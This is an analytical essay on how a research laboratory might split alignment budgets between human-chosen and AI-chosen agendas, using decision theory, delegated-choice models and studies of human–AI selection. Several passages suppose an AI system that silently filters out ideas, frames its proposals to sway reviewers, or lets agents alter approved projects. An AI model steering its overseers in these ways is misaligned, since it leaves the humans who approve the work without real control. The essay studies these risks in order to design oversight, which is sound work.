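If human-chosen work could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and AI-chosen work anything from 0 to 2.3, the AI system's share is 1.8/3.3, or 55 percent, close to the 57 percent in the table. But the formula assumes that the best case for one side can coincide with the worst case for the other. A system trained on its reviewers' approval may share their mistakes, which would rule out some of those combinations.

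### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns justify a split without any special concern for worst cases. The first researchers on a question usually get the easiest results, and the tenth adds less than the second. Suppose that the human-chosen and AI-chosen directions are separate, and that the value of each grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money buys twice the value:

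value = a√d + √(1 − d)

The best split makes the last unit of budget equally productive on both sides. That happens at

d = a²/(a² + 1)

With a = 2.3, the best share to delegate is 5.29/6.29, or about 84 percent. An even split yields 2.33, about 7 percent less than the best possible total of 2.51. Full delegation loses slightly more, about 8 percent. Under constant returns, an even split would have yielded 1.65 instead of 2.3, a loss of 28 percent. A laboratory that is unsure about a can put its average estimate into the formula, so someone who cares only about expected value should also be willing to split.

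How much splitting this argument supports depends on the curve relating value to budget. If value grows with the budget to the power of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best share at a = 2.3 is over 99.9 percent. Nobody has measured this curve for alignment agendas.

The assumption that the directions are separate matters even more, because an AI system can also spread its share over several agendas. If it funds four, each with square-root returns, and the human share funds one, the best share to give the system rises to about 95 percent. Diminishing returns are therefore mainly a reason to fund many directions. They support letting humans choose some of those directions only to the extent that humans would pick agendas the AI system leaves out, such as slow theoretical work that reviewers seldom reward.

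A laboratory can combine this argument with minimax regret. When *a* is between 0 and 2.3, square-root returns lower the share that minimises the largest regret from 57 percent to about 43 percent.

### Learning

The x-pox problem becomes easier if the disease arrives in two waves. The agency can give each treatment to half of the first wave, see who survives, and then save everyone in the second wave. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that an institution that always sticks with existing practice may never discover that the alternative was better.

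In the budget model, suppose a has a 40 percent chance of being 2.3 and is otherwise 0. Its average is 0.92, which is below 1, so a laboratory making a single decision would delegate nothing. Now suppose the laboratory has two equal budget periods, and that delegating 10 percent in the first would reveal a. This trial lowers the first period's expected value by 0.008. In the second period, the laboratory delegates everything if a is 2.3 and nothing if it is 0, which raises that period's expected value from 1 to 1.52.

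That is a very good return, but it justifies only a trial large enough to reveal a. Learning does not explain why a laboratory should keep delegating 40 or 60 percent year after year. Learning is also a weak reason to keep a human reserve when the AI system already looks better on average, since full delegation would reveal a too. In that case, the laboratory learns something from the reserve only if the value of human-chosen work is also uncertain.

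All of this assumes that results arrive in time to affect later budgets, that people can tell good results from bad ones, and that a system's early directions are evidence about its later ones. In an example of Manski's, the share of pupils in a school programme rises from 32.5 percent to 100 percent over four years as results come in. A school can count completed grades, but researchers at a laboratory might wait just as long and still disagree about whether an alignment agenda was sound.

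### Irreversible harm

Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as deploying a misaligned system because of a flawed safety result. Keeping part of the research under human direction may protect against them, depending on how the expected harm grows with the delegated share. If the harm is proportional to the share, it only lowers the average value of a, and the best choice is again to delegate everything or nothing. If a single bad result can do the damage however small the share, splitting the budget carries the full risk for only part of the benefit.

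Manski raises a similar difficulty about climate policy. Governments could apply different emissions rules to different firms to find out which work best, but carbon from any firm affects the whole planet's climate, so a bad rule would do damage beyond the firms that followed it. Research findings also spread. A company that adopts an unsound test of honesty will probably use it on all its models, whoever directed the rest of the research.

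A split does protect the laboratory if harm grows faster than the delegated share, which could happen if the human-chosen work catches the AI system's mistakes. Suppose the chance of a harmful mistake is proportional to d, and the chance that the human-chosen work misses it is also proportional to d. With h as the expected harm under full delegation,

value = 1 + d(a − 1) − h·d²

and the best share is (a − 1)/(2h), up to a maximum of 1. For a = 2.3 it is 65 percent if h is 1, and 33 percent if h is 2. If h is below 0.65, the laboratory should delegate everything. The protection in this example comes entirely from checking. Money that humans spent on unrelated questions would provide none, even if the questions were excellent.

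### Objections to minimax regret

Only the two extreme values of a affect the minimax-regret share. The formula is easier to judge in the form

d/(1 − d) = (U − 1)/(1 − L)

which compares the most the laboratory could gain per unit delegated with the most it could lose. With L at 0, raising U from 2.3 to 10 takes the share from 57 to 90 percent. With U at 2.3, lowering L from 0 to −10 reduces it to 11 percent. It makes no difference how unlikely those extremes are. Enthusiasts and pessimists can therefore both get the share they wanted by insisting on one remote possibility.

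The AI system's share also depends on which other options are available. In the earlier example, where the multiplier is either 0 or 2.3, the minimax-regret rule delegates 57 percent of the budget to the AI system. Suppose there is also an outside institute whose agenda would be worth 2 per unit of budget if the AI system's judgement is worthless, and −1 if it is good. The rule gives the institute nothing, but the AI system's share falls to 13 percent. The institute raises the best achievable result in the case where the AI system's judgement is worthless, so delegating any given share to the system now counts as a bigger loss in that case.

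The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that decision makers need a reasonable choice from the options they actually have, not consistency across hypothetical lists, and that Chernoff never showed that the inconsistency leads to worse results. This reply is reasonable when the list of options is fixed. But people propose and withdraw research options until the day the budget is decided, so anyone who understood the rule could shift the AI system's share by proposing an agenda that nobody will fund.

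Repeated decisions make the problem worse. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a student with an exam in two days who plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, studying on the first is no longer possible. If the student drops that lapsed option from the comparison, minimax regret can favour playing again, even though the student has learned nothing new. Keeping lapsed options in the comparison prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives. When new information does arrive, keeping those options is still necessary but no longer sufficient. A laboratory that used minimax regret in each budget round could likewise plan to start delegating next year and then put it off again.

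Bayesians would drop the rule altogether. They think the laboratory should assign probabilities to the possible values of a, however roughly, and maximise expected value. In support, they can cite theorems described in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, the first chapter of Manski's 2024 book *Discourse on Social Planning under Uncertainty*. These show that, in various settings, any option that no other option dominates is the best choice under some set of probabilities. (One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better.) In the constant-returns budget model, a 57 percent share is a best choice only if the laboratory's average estimate of a is exactly 1, in which case 20 percent or 90 percent would be just as good. If the right average is 1.5, the 57 percent split yields 1.28 instead of 1.5, about 14 percent less.

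Savage also provided the main foundation for the Bayesian side, as Manski recounts in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Three years after proposing minimax regret, Savage published axioms of consistent choice that imply maximising expected utility. Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 that thoughtful people, himself included, deliberately break those axioms when they distrust their own probabilities. James Berger, a Bayesian statistician, warned that an analysis can satisfy the axioms and still be terrible in practice if the starting probabilities are poor. Dominitz and Manski (2025) similarly argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers dealing with missing data often have little credible basis for choosing those probabilities.

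A laboratory could take a middle position by giving a range of probabilities and minimising the largest expected regret over that range. In the two-value example, this either leaves the share unchanged or settles the question completely. If the chance that a is 2.3 lies somewhere between 30 and 60 percent, the share is still 57 percent. If it lies between 50 and 60 percent, the average of a is above 1 throughout the range, so the laboratory should delegate everything.

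The Bayesians seem right that ignoring likelihood is a serious flaw, particularly when someone can choose the bounds to suit a conclusion. But we can't apply their rule without knowing whether the average of a is above or below 1, and no test has established that for safety agendas.

### When nobody can justify the bounds

Minimax regret is meant for people who cannot defend a set of probabilities, but they may be equally unable to defend L and U. Suppose a laboratory's managers agree only that L is between −1 and 0.5 and U is between 1.5 and 5. Depending on the values they pick, they would delegate anywhere from 20 to 89 percent under the rule. They could use the widest bounds, −1 and 5, which give 67 percent, but they have no better reason to stop at −1 than at −3. Manski also points out that decision theory covers only "known unknowns". The lower bound cannot reflect ways for AI-directed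 research to go wrong that nobody has thought of.

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, gives some support for splitting a budget evenly when little is known about the options. When ambiguity is high and similar for all the options, an even split comes close to maximising the worst-case expected value. Minimax regret also gives an even split if the largest gain and the largest loss from delegating are equal. But the first result assumes similar ambiguity, which looks doubtful here because laboratories have decades of experience with human-chosen research and very little with research directed by an AI system.

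Evidence could narrow the bounds, but only if it applies to research agendas. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical decision theory, a planner using minimax regret should follow an experiment's result when doubts about its validity are small, give it less weight as those doubts grow, and ignore it if they are severe enough. Most of the evidence on AI research taste comes from fixed problems with quick feedback. For a planner who severely doubts that it applies to agendas, this evidence does not narrow the bounds.

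Manski notes a related weakness: the rule can leave data unused if the cases vary continuously and the planner assumes nothing about how one case bears on another. Research agendas may be cases of this kind. Even when the rule does use noisy data, the answer can depend on how the planner measures regret. Squaring the regret changes nothing in the budget model without data, because the two largest losses are still equal at the same share. But for experimental data, *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that squared regret always leads to a split, however narrow the range of possible effects, while ordinary regret can favour committing fully to one side.

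Maximising expected value doesn't require the bounds, but it is just as sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose a is 2.3 except for a small chance that it is −50. If that chance is 2 percent, the average is 1.25 and the laboratory should delegate everything. If it is 3 percent, the average is 0.73 and the laboratory should delegate nothing. Nobody can estimate the chance of a research disaster to within a percentage point. Minimax regret, with L at −50, would delegate 2.5 percent in either case, and would do the same even if the chance were one in a billion.

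Such a laboratory therefore cannot use either rule to decide what share to delegate. Minimax regret still has a modest use, because its formula can be reversed to find the ratio of gain to loss that a proposed share implies. A manager who wants to delegate 40 percent on these grounds is assuming that the largest possible gain is two-thirds of the largest possible loss, and one who wants to delegate 70 percent is assuming that it is 2.3 times the largest possible loss. Colleagues can debate these ratios more productively than the percentages.

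Diminishing returns help more, because small deviations from the best share lose little value. Under square-root returns, delegating 70 percent loses at most about 2 percent of the achievable value for any a between 1 and 2.3. The same share loses 14 percent if a is 0.5, and 45 percent if a is 0. If returns diminish roughly that fast, finding out whether the AI system's directions are nearly worthless matters much more than finding out whether they are somewhat or much better than the humans'.

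## Letting the AI propose and humans select

Splitting a budget limits how much a laboratory can lose on an AI system's worst research directions, but the laboratory still pays for them. If the AI system instead writes proposals and people choose among them, people can reject the worst directions before the laboratory spends money on them. How much this helps depends on how well people can judge the proposals and on which proposals they see.

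### From idea to funded project

A person usually starts the process by writing a brief that names a topic and some constraints, and the AI system then generates ideas. According to *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), researchers who build such systems treat generation as largely solved. They find it harder to tell which of many plausible candidates are correct or promising.

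*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested AI ideas that had gone through several rounds of automatic selection before a human reviewer read any of them. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read ten related papers on a topic and wrote 4,000 ideas. Software deleted near-duplicates, leaving about 200, which Claude expanded into full proposals and ranked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the ranking as a Swiss tournament, in which entries with similar records meet in each round.

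The person who writes the brief has some influence over the ideas, but the AI system has far more when it filters them, because nobody reads what it discards. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that selection happens twice, first when machine effort is divided among searches, simulations and analyses.

A project selected by an AI system can show no sign of a flaw in how it was chosen. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports an experiment on The AI Scientist v2, a system that runs several candidate projects and picks one to develop or report. Over 200 trials with five candidates each, the system picked the top-ranked candidate 82 percent of the time. When the experimenters inverted the candidates' results on test data, its choices changed greatly. The system had been relying on test results that it should have ignored, and a person who saw only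 the winning project could not have noticed.

The AI system also writes the descriptions that people read before choosing between its proposals, so it influences which risks they hear about and how confident the predictions sound. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that in Google's Co-Scientist, for instance, several agents generate, criticise and refine biomedical hypotheses, while researchers set the objectives and decide which proposals to test in the laboratory.

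After a project is selected, whoever carries it out also has some influence over it. In Si and colleagues' study, the people who executed the ideas made about three changes to each, and the rules limited those changes to experimental details such as datasets and baselines. A laboratory whose AI agents run the chosen projects would need a similar rule, because the agents could otherwise turn an approved project into something that nobody chose.

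The reviewers can reject every proposal, but they cannot fund an idea that the AI system discarded earlier or never generated.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have long studied the same difficulty inside companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and the superior can always overrule the recommendation. But if their interests are close enough, a superior who has not learned what the projects are worth will sensibly approve it, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

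With human reviewers as the superior and an AI system as the subordinate, the model gives

value to the laboratory = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of reviewing

Here B is the value of the project that is best for the laboratory. E is the chance that the reviewers learn what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the AI system does. The share of B that the laboratory can expect from the AI system's favourite project is α. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the reviewers' own knowledge settles 20 percent of the decisions and the AI system's recommendation settles 72 percent, although the reviewers sign off on all of them. (In the other 8 percent nobody knows enough, and no project goes ahead.)

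Aghion and Tirole describe overload as one way superiors lose control, because those with too many decisions have little time to inform themselves about each. A longer list of AI proposals can therefore weaken human control, since each extra proposal leaves less time to read the others. In their model, the subordinate also chooses which projects to describe to the superior, much as an AI system does when it filters its own ideas.

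In the model, one benefit of giving up formal authority is that subordinates investigate harder when nobody can overrule them. This seems less relevant to AI systems, since how hard they search depends mostly on their training and compute budget.

### Why it can pay to turn down good proposals

A laboratory can improve the proposals it receives by announcing in advance what it will accept. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can verify the characteristics of the project an agent chooses but doesn't know which other projects the agent could have chosen.

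Suppose an AI system can offer a laboratory one of two proposals, and its training has taught it to favour the first, which is worth 1 to the laboratory, over the second, which is worth 3. If the laboratory accepts any proposal with a positive value, it will get the first, whereas requiring a value of at least 2 will get it the second. But sometimes only the first proposal will be available, and the stricter rule will leave the laboratory with nothing. A 2008 draft by Armstrong and Vickers shows that the best rule still forbids some good projects, because doing so may induce the agent to offer a better one.

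Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) worked out how much such a rule can guarantee in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. Their agent looks at a set of possible projects, whose values are independent and never negative, and proposes one. The principal accepts it only if its value exceeds a threshold, set so that the best project in the set exceeds it exactly half the time. The principal can then expect at least half the value of the best project, however badly the agent's interests clash with the principal's.

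The proof is short. Half the time, at least one project qualifies. The agent gains nothing from a rejection, so it then proposes a qualifying project and the principal receives at least θ, which contributes θ/2 on average. Many qualifying projects are worth more than θ. For any one project, there is at least an even chance that no other qualifies, and in that case the agent must propose this one if it qualifies. If M is the sum of all the projects' expected margins above θ, the principal therefore gets at least another M/2 on average. The best project is worth at most θ + M on average, and the principal gets at least half of that, (θ + M)/2.

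If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's, a different threshold raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) describes extensions to choosing several projects at once, with a guarantee of a quarter under some common constraints, such as a cap on the number of projects.

A guarantee of at least half is reassuring when the system has completely different aims. But the rule accepts nothing in half of all rounds, and it requires the principal to know n and the distribution of values. Above all, the principal must be able to see what the proposed project is worth.

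### When nobody can observe the value

Armstrong and Vickers's draft allows a project's outcome to be uncertain, provided that both sides have the same information when the agent makes its choice. This is a demanding assumption for an alignment agenda. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, explain that theorists often accept it because a false claim may come to light once somebody carries out the project, and the agent's reputation may then suffer. They regard the assumption as impractical for one-off decisions and where verification is expensive.

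The guarantee can disappear when the principal cannot check the value of what the agent proposes. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) gives an example with n numbered projects, each worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. The agent always prefers the highest-numbered project, and the principal can only announce which project numbers it will allow. With ten projects, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is valuable, but the agent proposes the highest-numbered project allowed, which has only a 10 percent chance of being valuable. With 100 projects, the chances are 63 percent and 1 percent. Changing which projects are allowed does not improve the chance that the proposed project is valuable.

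A laboratory could pay to check a proposal, perhaps with a pilot study. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who can lie about a proposal's value and a principal who can pay to find out the truth. Checking whatever the agent proposes and searching without the agent can each do arbitrarily badly compared with the best procedure. But if asking the agent costs nothing, the better of the two always achieves at least a third of what the best procedure would. This is encouraging for research where a pilot study is informative, but for a hard-to-supervise agenda, a pilot may not reveal a proposal's value however much the laboratory spends.

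The laboratory can still set a minimum reviewer score for proposals. By Kleinberg and Kleinberg's argument, it is then guaranteed at least half of the best available score, though this is useful only to the extent that the scores track value.

### What selection is worth

Selection accuracy is the correlation between a judge's scores for proposals and the proposals' true value. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who might as well pick at random. Suppose that scores and values both follow a bell curve, and call the standard deviation of the values their spread. A proposal whose score is z standard deviations above average is then, on average, worth (accuracy × z) spreads more than a typical proposal. The judge picks the highest of n scores, so

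expected gain = selection accuracy × spread × expected maximum of n draws

The last term is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.85 for three proposals, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The gains below are measured in spreads, relative to picking at random.

| Selection accuracy | 3 proposals | 10 proposals | 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
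| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

If the humans' accuracy is 0.3 and the AI system's is 0.6, letting humans choose among ten proposals loses 0.46 spreads of value on average. If a typical proposal is worth 1 and the spread is 0.5, the humans' choice is worth 1.23 on average and the AI system's is worth 1.46, so human selection loses about 16 percent of the value. The laboratory cannot easily make up this loss by giving the humans more proposals, because they would need more than 500 to match what the AI system achieves with ten. The AI system would do better choosing from three proposals than the humans would choosing from ten.

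Much less is lost if the AI system has already filtered the proposals. Suppose it cuts 200 proposals to the ten it rates highest, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the humans'. The average proposal on the shortlist is then about 1.2 spreads better than a typical one, and the humans' choice adds about 0.3. The total of roughly 1.5 compares with 1.65 if the AI system also makes the final choice, and with 0.8 if the humans rank all 200 without help. However, about four-fifths of the gain now comes from the filter, so if it favours the wrong kind of proposal, the humans' small contribution will not correct the error.

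The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same whoever writes the proposals. A system trained on reviewers' approval may produce ten proposals that all look good to them. Differences between the proposals' scores would then depend more on presentation, and accuracy would fall.

### Why the winning proposal disappoints

The top-ranked proposal usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the judges overrated it. It therefore tends to turn out worse than the judges expected, even when their scores are accurate on average.

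The size of the effect follows from the same model. If the judges' estimates of value are noisy but right on average, then

expected true lead = (selection accuracy)² × apparent lead

where the lead is the winner's distance above an average proposal. With an accuracy of 0.3 and ten proposals, the winner appears to be 5.1 spreads better than average, but the expected true lead is only 0.46 spreads. With an accuracy of 0.6, it appears to be 2.6 spreads better and is really 0.92 better. A longer menu makes the overrating worse, because the winner has to beat more rivals and is likely to have had more luck.

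The proposal with the highest score is still the best bet, but its score is probably too high, which matters when a laboratory uses the score to decide how much to spend. Anyone who compares the top proposal from an AI-written list with a single proposal from a human colleague should also discount the AI's proposal more heavily.

### Ratings before and after the work

Si and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well experts' ratings of AI ideas match the results of carrying them out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea for a study of language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then assessed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had rated the ideas before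 they were carried out, using the same scales from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After execution they scored lower on every measure, though with so few projects these final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference was statistically significant on every measure.

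The winner's curse cannot explain the fall, because the ideas were assigned at random rather than picked for their high ratings. Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation, since reviewers judged the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but the result held when those six were excluded.

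A better explanation is that reviewers of an idea tend to assume it will work. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once results existed, reviewers paid close attention to them, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

The study also provides a direct estimate of selection accuracy, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution, which was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Taken at face value, choosing the highest-rated AI idea was no better than choosing at random. But the samples are tiny. With 24 projects, the 95 percent interval for the AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so it still includes the accuracy of 0.3 used above. The scores after execution are also opinions, and errors in them pull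 the correlation towards zero.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and the ideas were all about ways to prompt language models. Current systems may well have better ideas, but people may not have become better at rating them, and a system that writes more persuasively could make that harder.

### How scientists judge AI hypotheses

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,182 ratings in two waves from 57 researchers in six scientific departments. Alongside AI-generated ideas, each researcher repeatedly rated one "control" idea that never changed, and their judgements of it drifted over time. A laboratory that reviews some proposals in March and others in June may therefore favour one batch because the reviewers' standards have changed. It could reduce this problem by scoring competing proposals together and including a familiar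 proposal in each round.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses about the subject of one of their own papers, some taken from the paper and others generated by AI models. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and gave more weight to whether a hypothesis was probably true than to whether it was new. People who choose this way will tend to pick the least surprising hypotheses from a list.

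The models also never proposed a null hypothesis, which states that an expected effect doesn't exist, unprompted. Some of the most useful findings in alignment research would be of this kind, such as evidence that a popular training method does nothing for honesty, but a reviewer can't select a study that no system proposes.

Selecting among an AI's proposals is much easier when a test soon follows, as in drug research. In a 2025 liver study that Thakur describes, researchers tested 25 drugs on small lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Two of the three AI-recommended drugs aimed at a particular class of targets significantly reduced scarring. The AI's proposals therefore included good candidates, but the result does not show that the researchers chose well among them, because nobody reported how the rejected hypotheses would have performed.

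### When people overrule an AI system

The largest body of evidence on human decisions with AI advice comes from settings other than research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as happens when a human chooses from a menu of AI proposals.

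Combinations of humans and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat the humans alone by 0.46 when the humans were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, while people who saw the AI's answers reached 69 percent. In another task from the same experiment, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

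A weaker judge can still improve the selection. If the AI system's estimates have an accuracy of 0.6, the humans' have an accuracy of 0.3, and their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two has an accuracy of 0.63. The gain from choosing among ten proposals then rises from 0.92 to 0.97 spreads. But the humans' estimates should get only about 15 percent of the weight, and people with the final say can easily give their own opinion much more.

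In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar problem at 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, even though they had met the applicants and could have known things that the test missed.

These findings should be applied to research with some care. Companies hire many people for similar jobs and soon learn how long they stay, and forecasters make many predictions and eventually learn which were right. A laboratory funds only a handful of very different agendas, and people there may disagree for years about how they turned out. This probably makes human overrides worse, because people get little chance to learn when their instincts are reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis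 of the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' figures, found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they did not.

The lack of feedback also weakens the case for deferring to the AI system. Deferring to a job test makes sense once there are records of it predicting who will do well, but no such records exist for AI judgement of alignment agendas. A laboratory doesn't know whose judgement is better, so it can't tell whether to expect the 0.54 loss or the 0.46 gain.

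The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where people created something, the average effect was a gain of 0.19, although this could be due to chance. Researchers might therefore contribute more by rewriting proposals with the AI system than by picking from its finished list.

### Improving the menu

If the AI system's list of proposals has gaps, the obvious response is to add human proposals. This helps most if people propose things that the AI system doesn't. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) makes the relevant comparison by setting the whole distribution of AI ideas against that of human papers, whereas earlier studies mostly rated individual ideas. But the human proposals also have to be selected. Reviewers choosing from a mix of Si and colleagues' AI and human ideas would have favoured the AI ideas as written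 proposals, by 5.38 to 4.60, and the human ideas after execution. A laboratory that adds human proposals but keeps its old way of scoring may therefore reject them.

Hiding authorship can stop reviewers from scoring a proposal lower or higher because an AI wrote it, but it doesn't help with proposals that read better than they are. Si and colleagues' reviewers did not know who had written the ideas and still overrated those from the AI. Blinding may also fail, as Zhong and colleagues' reviewers correctly labelled most of the AI proposals they read. It also hides information that reviewers would want if, for example, scores typically fell by two points after execution for AI proposals and by 0.6 for human ones. Reviewers could score proposals blind, then learn who wrote them and correct for this difference before the final decision.

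Requiring variety helps prevent a menu from offering ten versions of one idea. The gain from selection is proportional to the spread in the candidates' value, so near-copies that halve the spread at least halve the gain. In Si and colleagues' process, about 95 percent of the initial ideas were near-duplicates of others. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* adds that ranking candidates one at a time can hide a weakness in the whole portfolio, and that selection can eliminate alternatives before anyone has explored them properly.

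Software that compares wording will catch near-copies but may miss an assumption that proposals share. A laboratory would do better to specify the differences it wants, such as one agenda that will take more than a year, one that is mainly theoretical, and one that tests whether a favourite method fails. This counters a system's tendency to leave out what reviewers seldom reward. Some places on the menu will then go to proposals with lower scores, but little is lost when the scores are inaccurate.

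Reviewers can also ask to see a sample of the rejected proposals. This often shows them whether the filter removed a whole category, though they may still be unable to tell whether it picked the best proposals. If 19 of the 190 rejected proposals are theoretical and the menu of ten includes no theoretical ones, a random sample of ten rejects has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. The sample must be random, and someone other than the AI system should draw it. Even a complete list of rejects would not reveal ideas that the system never generated, so this check works best together with human proposals.

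A veto can reduce the loss from human selection when the AI system judges better. The system picks one proposal, and people intervene only if they see something badly wrong. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that in their model, accepting or rejecting a single proposal can achieve anything that a more elaborate procedure can. This result again depends on people being able to observe the proposal's value, but a veto can lose little even when they observe it poorly. With the earlier accuracies of 0.6 for the system and 0.3 for the humans, the humans might veto a pick only if it falls in the lowest fifth of their own scale, and then accept the system's second choice. They would veto about one pick in eight, and the average gain would stay close to 0.92 spreads, compared with 0.46 if they chose themselves.

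Letting the AI system pick a proposal, subject to a human veto, is attractive if the system's judgement is better than people's and its worst mistakes are easy to recognise. If its judgement is poor in ways that people can't see, a veto protects less than choosing from a varied set of proposals, because the humans consider only the system's top pick. Vetoes can also become a formality when reviewers are short of time, or a way for reviewers to make the choice themselves if they keep rejecting picks until their own favourite appears. A laboratory could guard against both problems by setting the grounds for a veto in advance and recording how often people use it.

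## Reserving a budget for agendas that humans choose

People can use a veto to block an AI system's choice, but not to fund a question that the system never raised. A human reserve lets them fund such questions because they decide which agendas it supports, regardless of how the AI system would have ranked them.

### What goes into the reserve

A research budget consists of money, compute, staff time and AI labour, meaning the hours that AI agents work. Reserving a share of one does not secure the others. If a laboratory reserves 20 percent of its money but an AI system decides whose experiments run first, the human-chosen projects may wait months for chips. Where agents do most of the work, compute and AI labour are most worth reserving. Staff time is also worth reserving, because people need time away from reviewing AI proposals to come up with their own questions.

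Research belongs to the reserve because a person chose the question, even if AI agents do all the work. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) makes a similar division. In March, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. For at least 18 months, people would still turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. The forecast may overstate how long human judgement will be needed, since it was written for a team whose core function, according to Africa, is such judgement. But one part of the argument holds whatever the dates. When experiments take less effort to run, each question receives more work, so it matters more whether the question was a good one.

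Having human researchers do the reserved work themselves would be far more expensive than using AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour, while model use for one research agent cost about $4 an hour.

### What it protects against, and when it fails

If a laboratory lets its AI agents choose every agenda, and they all overrate the same test of honesty, all of its research may come to depend on that test. With a reserve for agendas that humans choose, some of the research probably won't depend on it, and the results of that research may reveal the problem. The reserve can also pay for work that AI systems tend to leave out, such as slow theory or a study designed to show that a popular method does nothing. It also lets the laboratory compare human-chosen agendas with the AI system's.

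A reserve also keeps people in practice. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) suggests that groups which care about developing scientists should ask both whether AI can do a task and whether delegating it erodes expertise they want to keep. The evidence for such erosion comes from skills simpler than research taste. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at debugging, and had not saved a significant amount of time. The experiment did not test research taste, which may fade more slowly or faster. If the aim is practice, a small reserve could be enough, because how much people learn depends on how many questions they choose and follow to the end, and extra compute for each question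 adds little.

The protection disappears if people get their ideas from the same AI systems. If a fraction c of the agendas in the reserve originally came from those systems, then

independent reserve = r(1 − c)

where r is the reserve's share of the budget. With a 20 percent reserve and three-quarters of its agendas suggested by AI, only 5 percent of the budget is independent, although the accounts still show 20. Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI system had ranked first. They therefore recommend checking something visible: a named researcher answers for each question and can give reasons for it. That helps, but a capable researcher can give excellent reasons for an idea that came from a chatbot. Asking people to write down their questions before they consult an AI system would protect independence better, though outside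 supervised settings it depends on their honesty.

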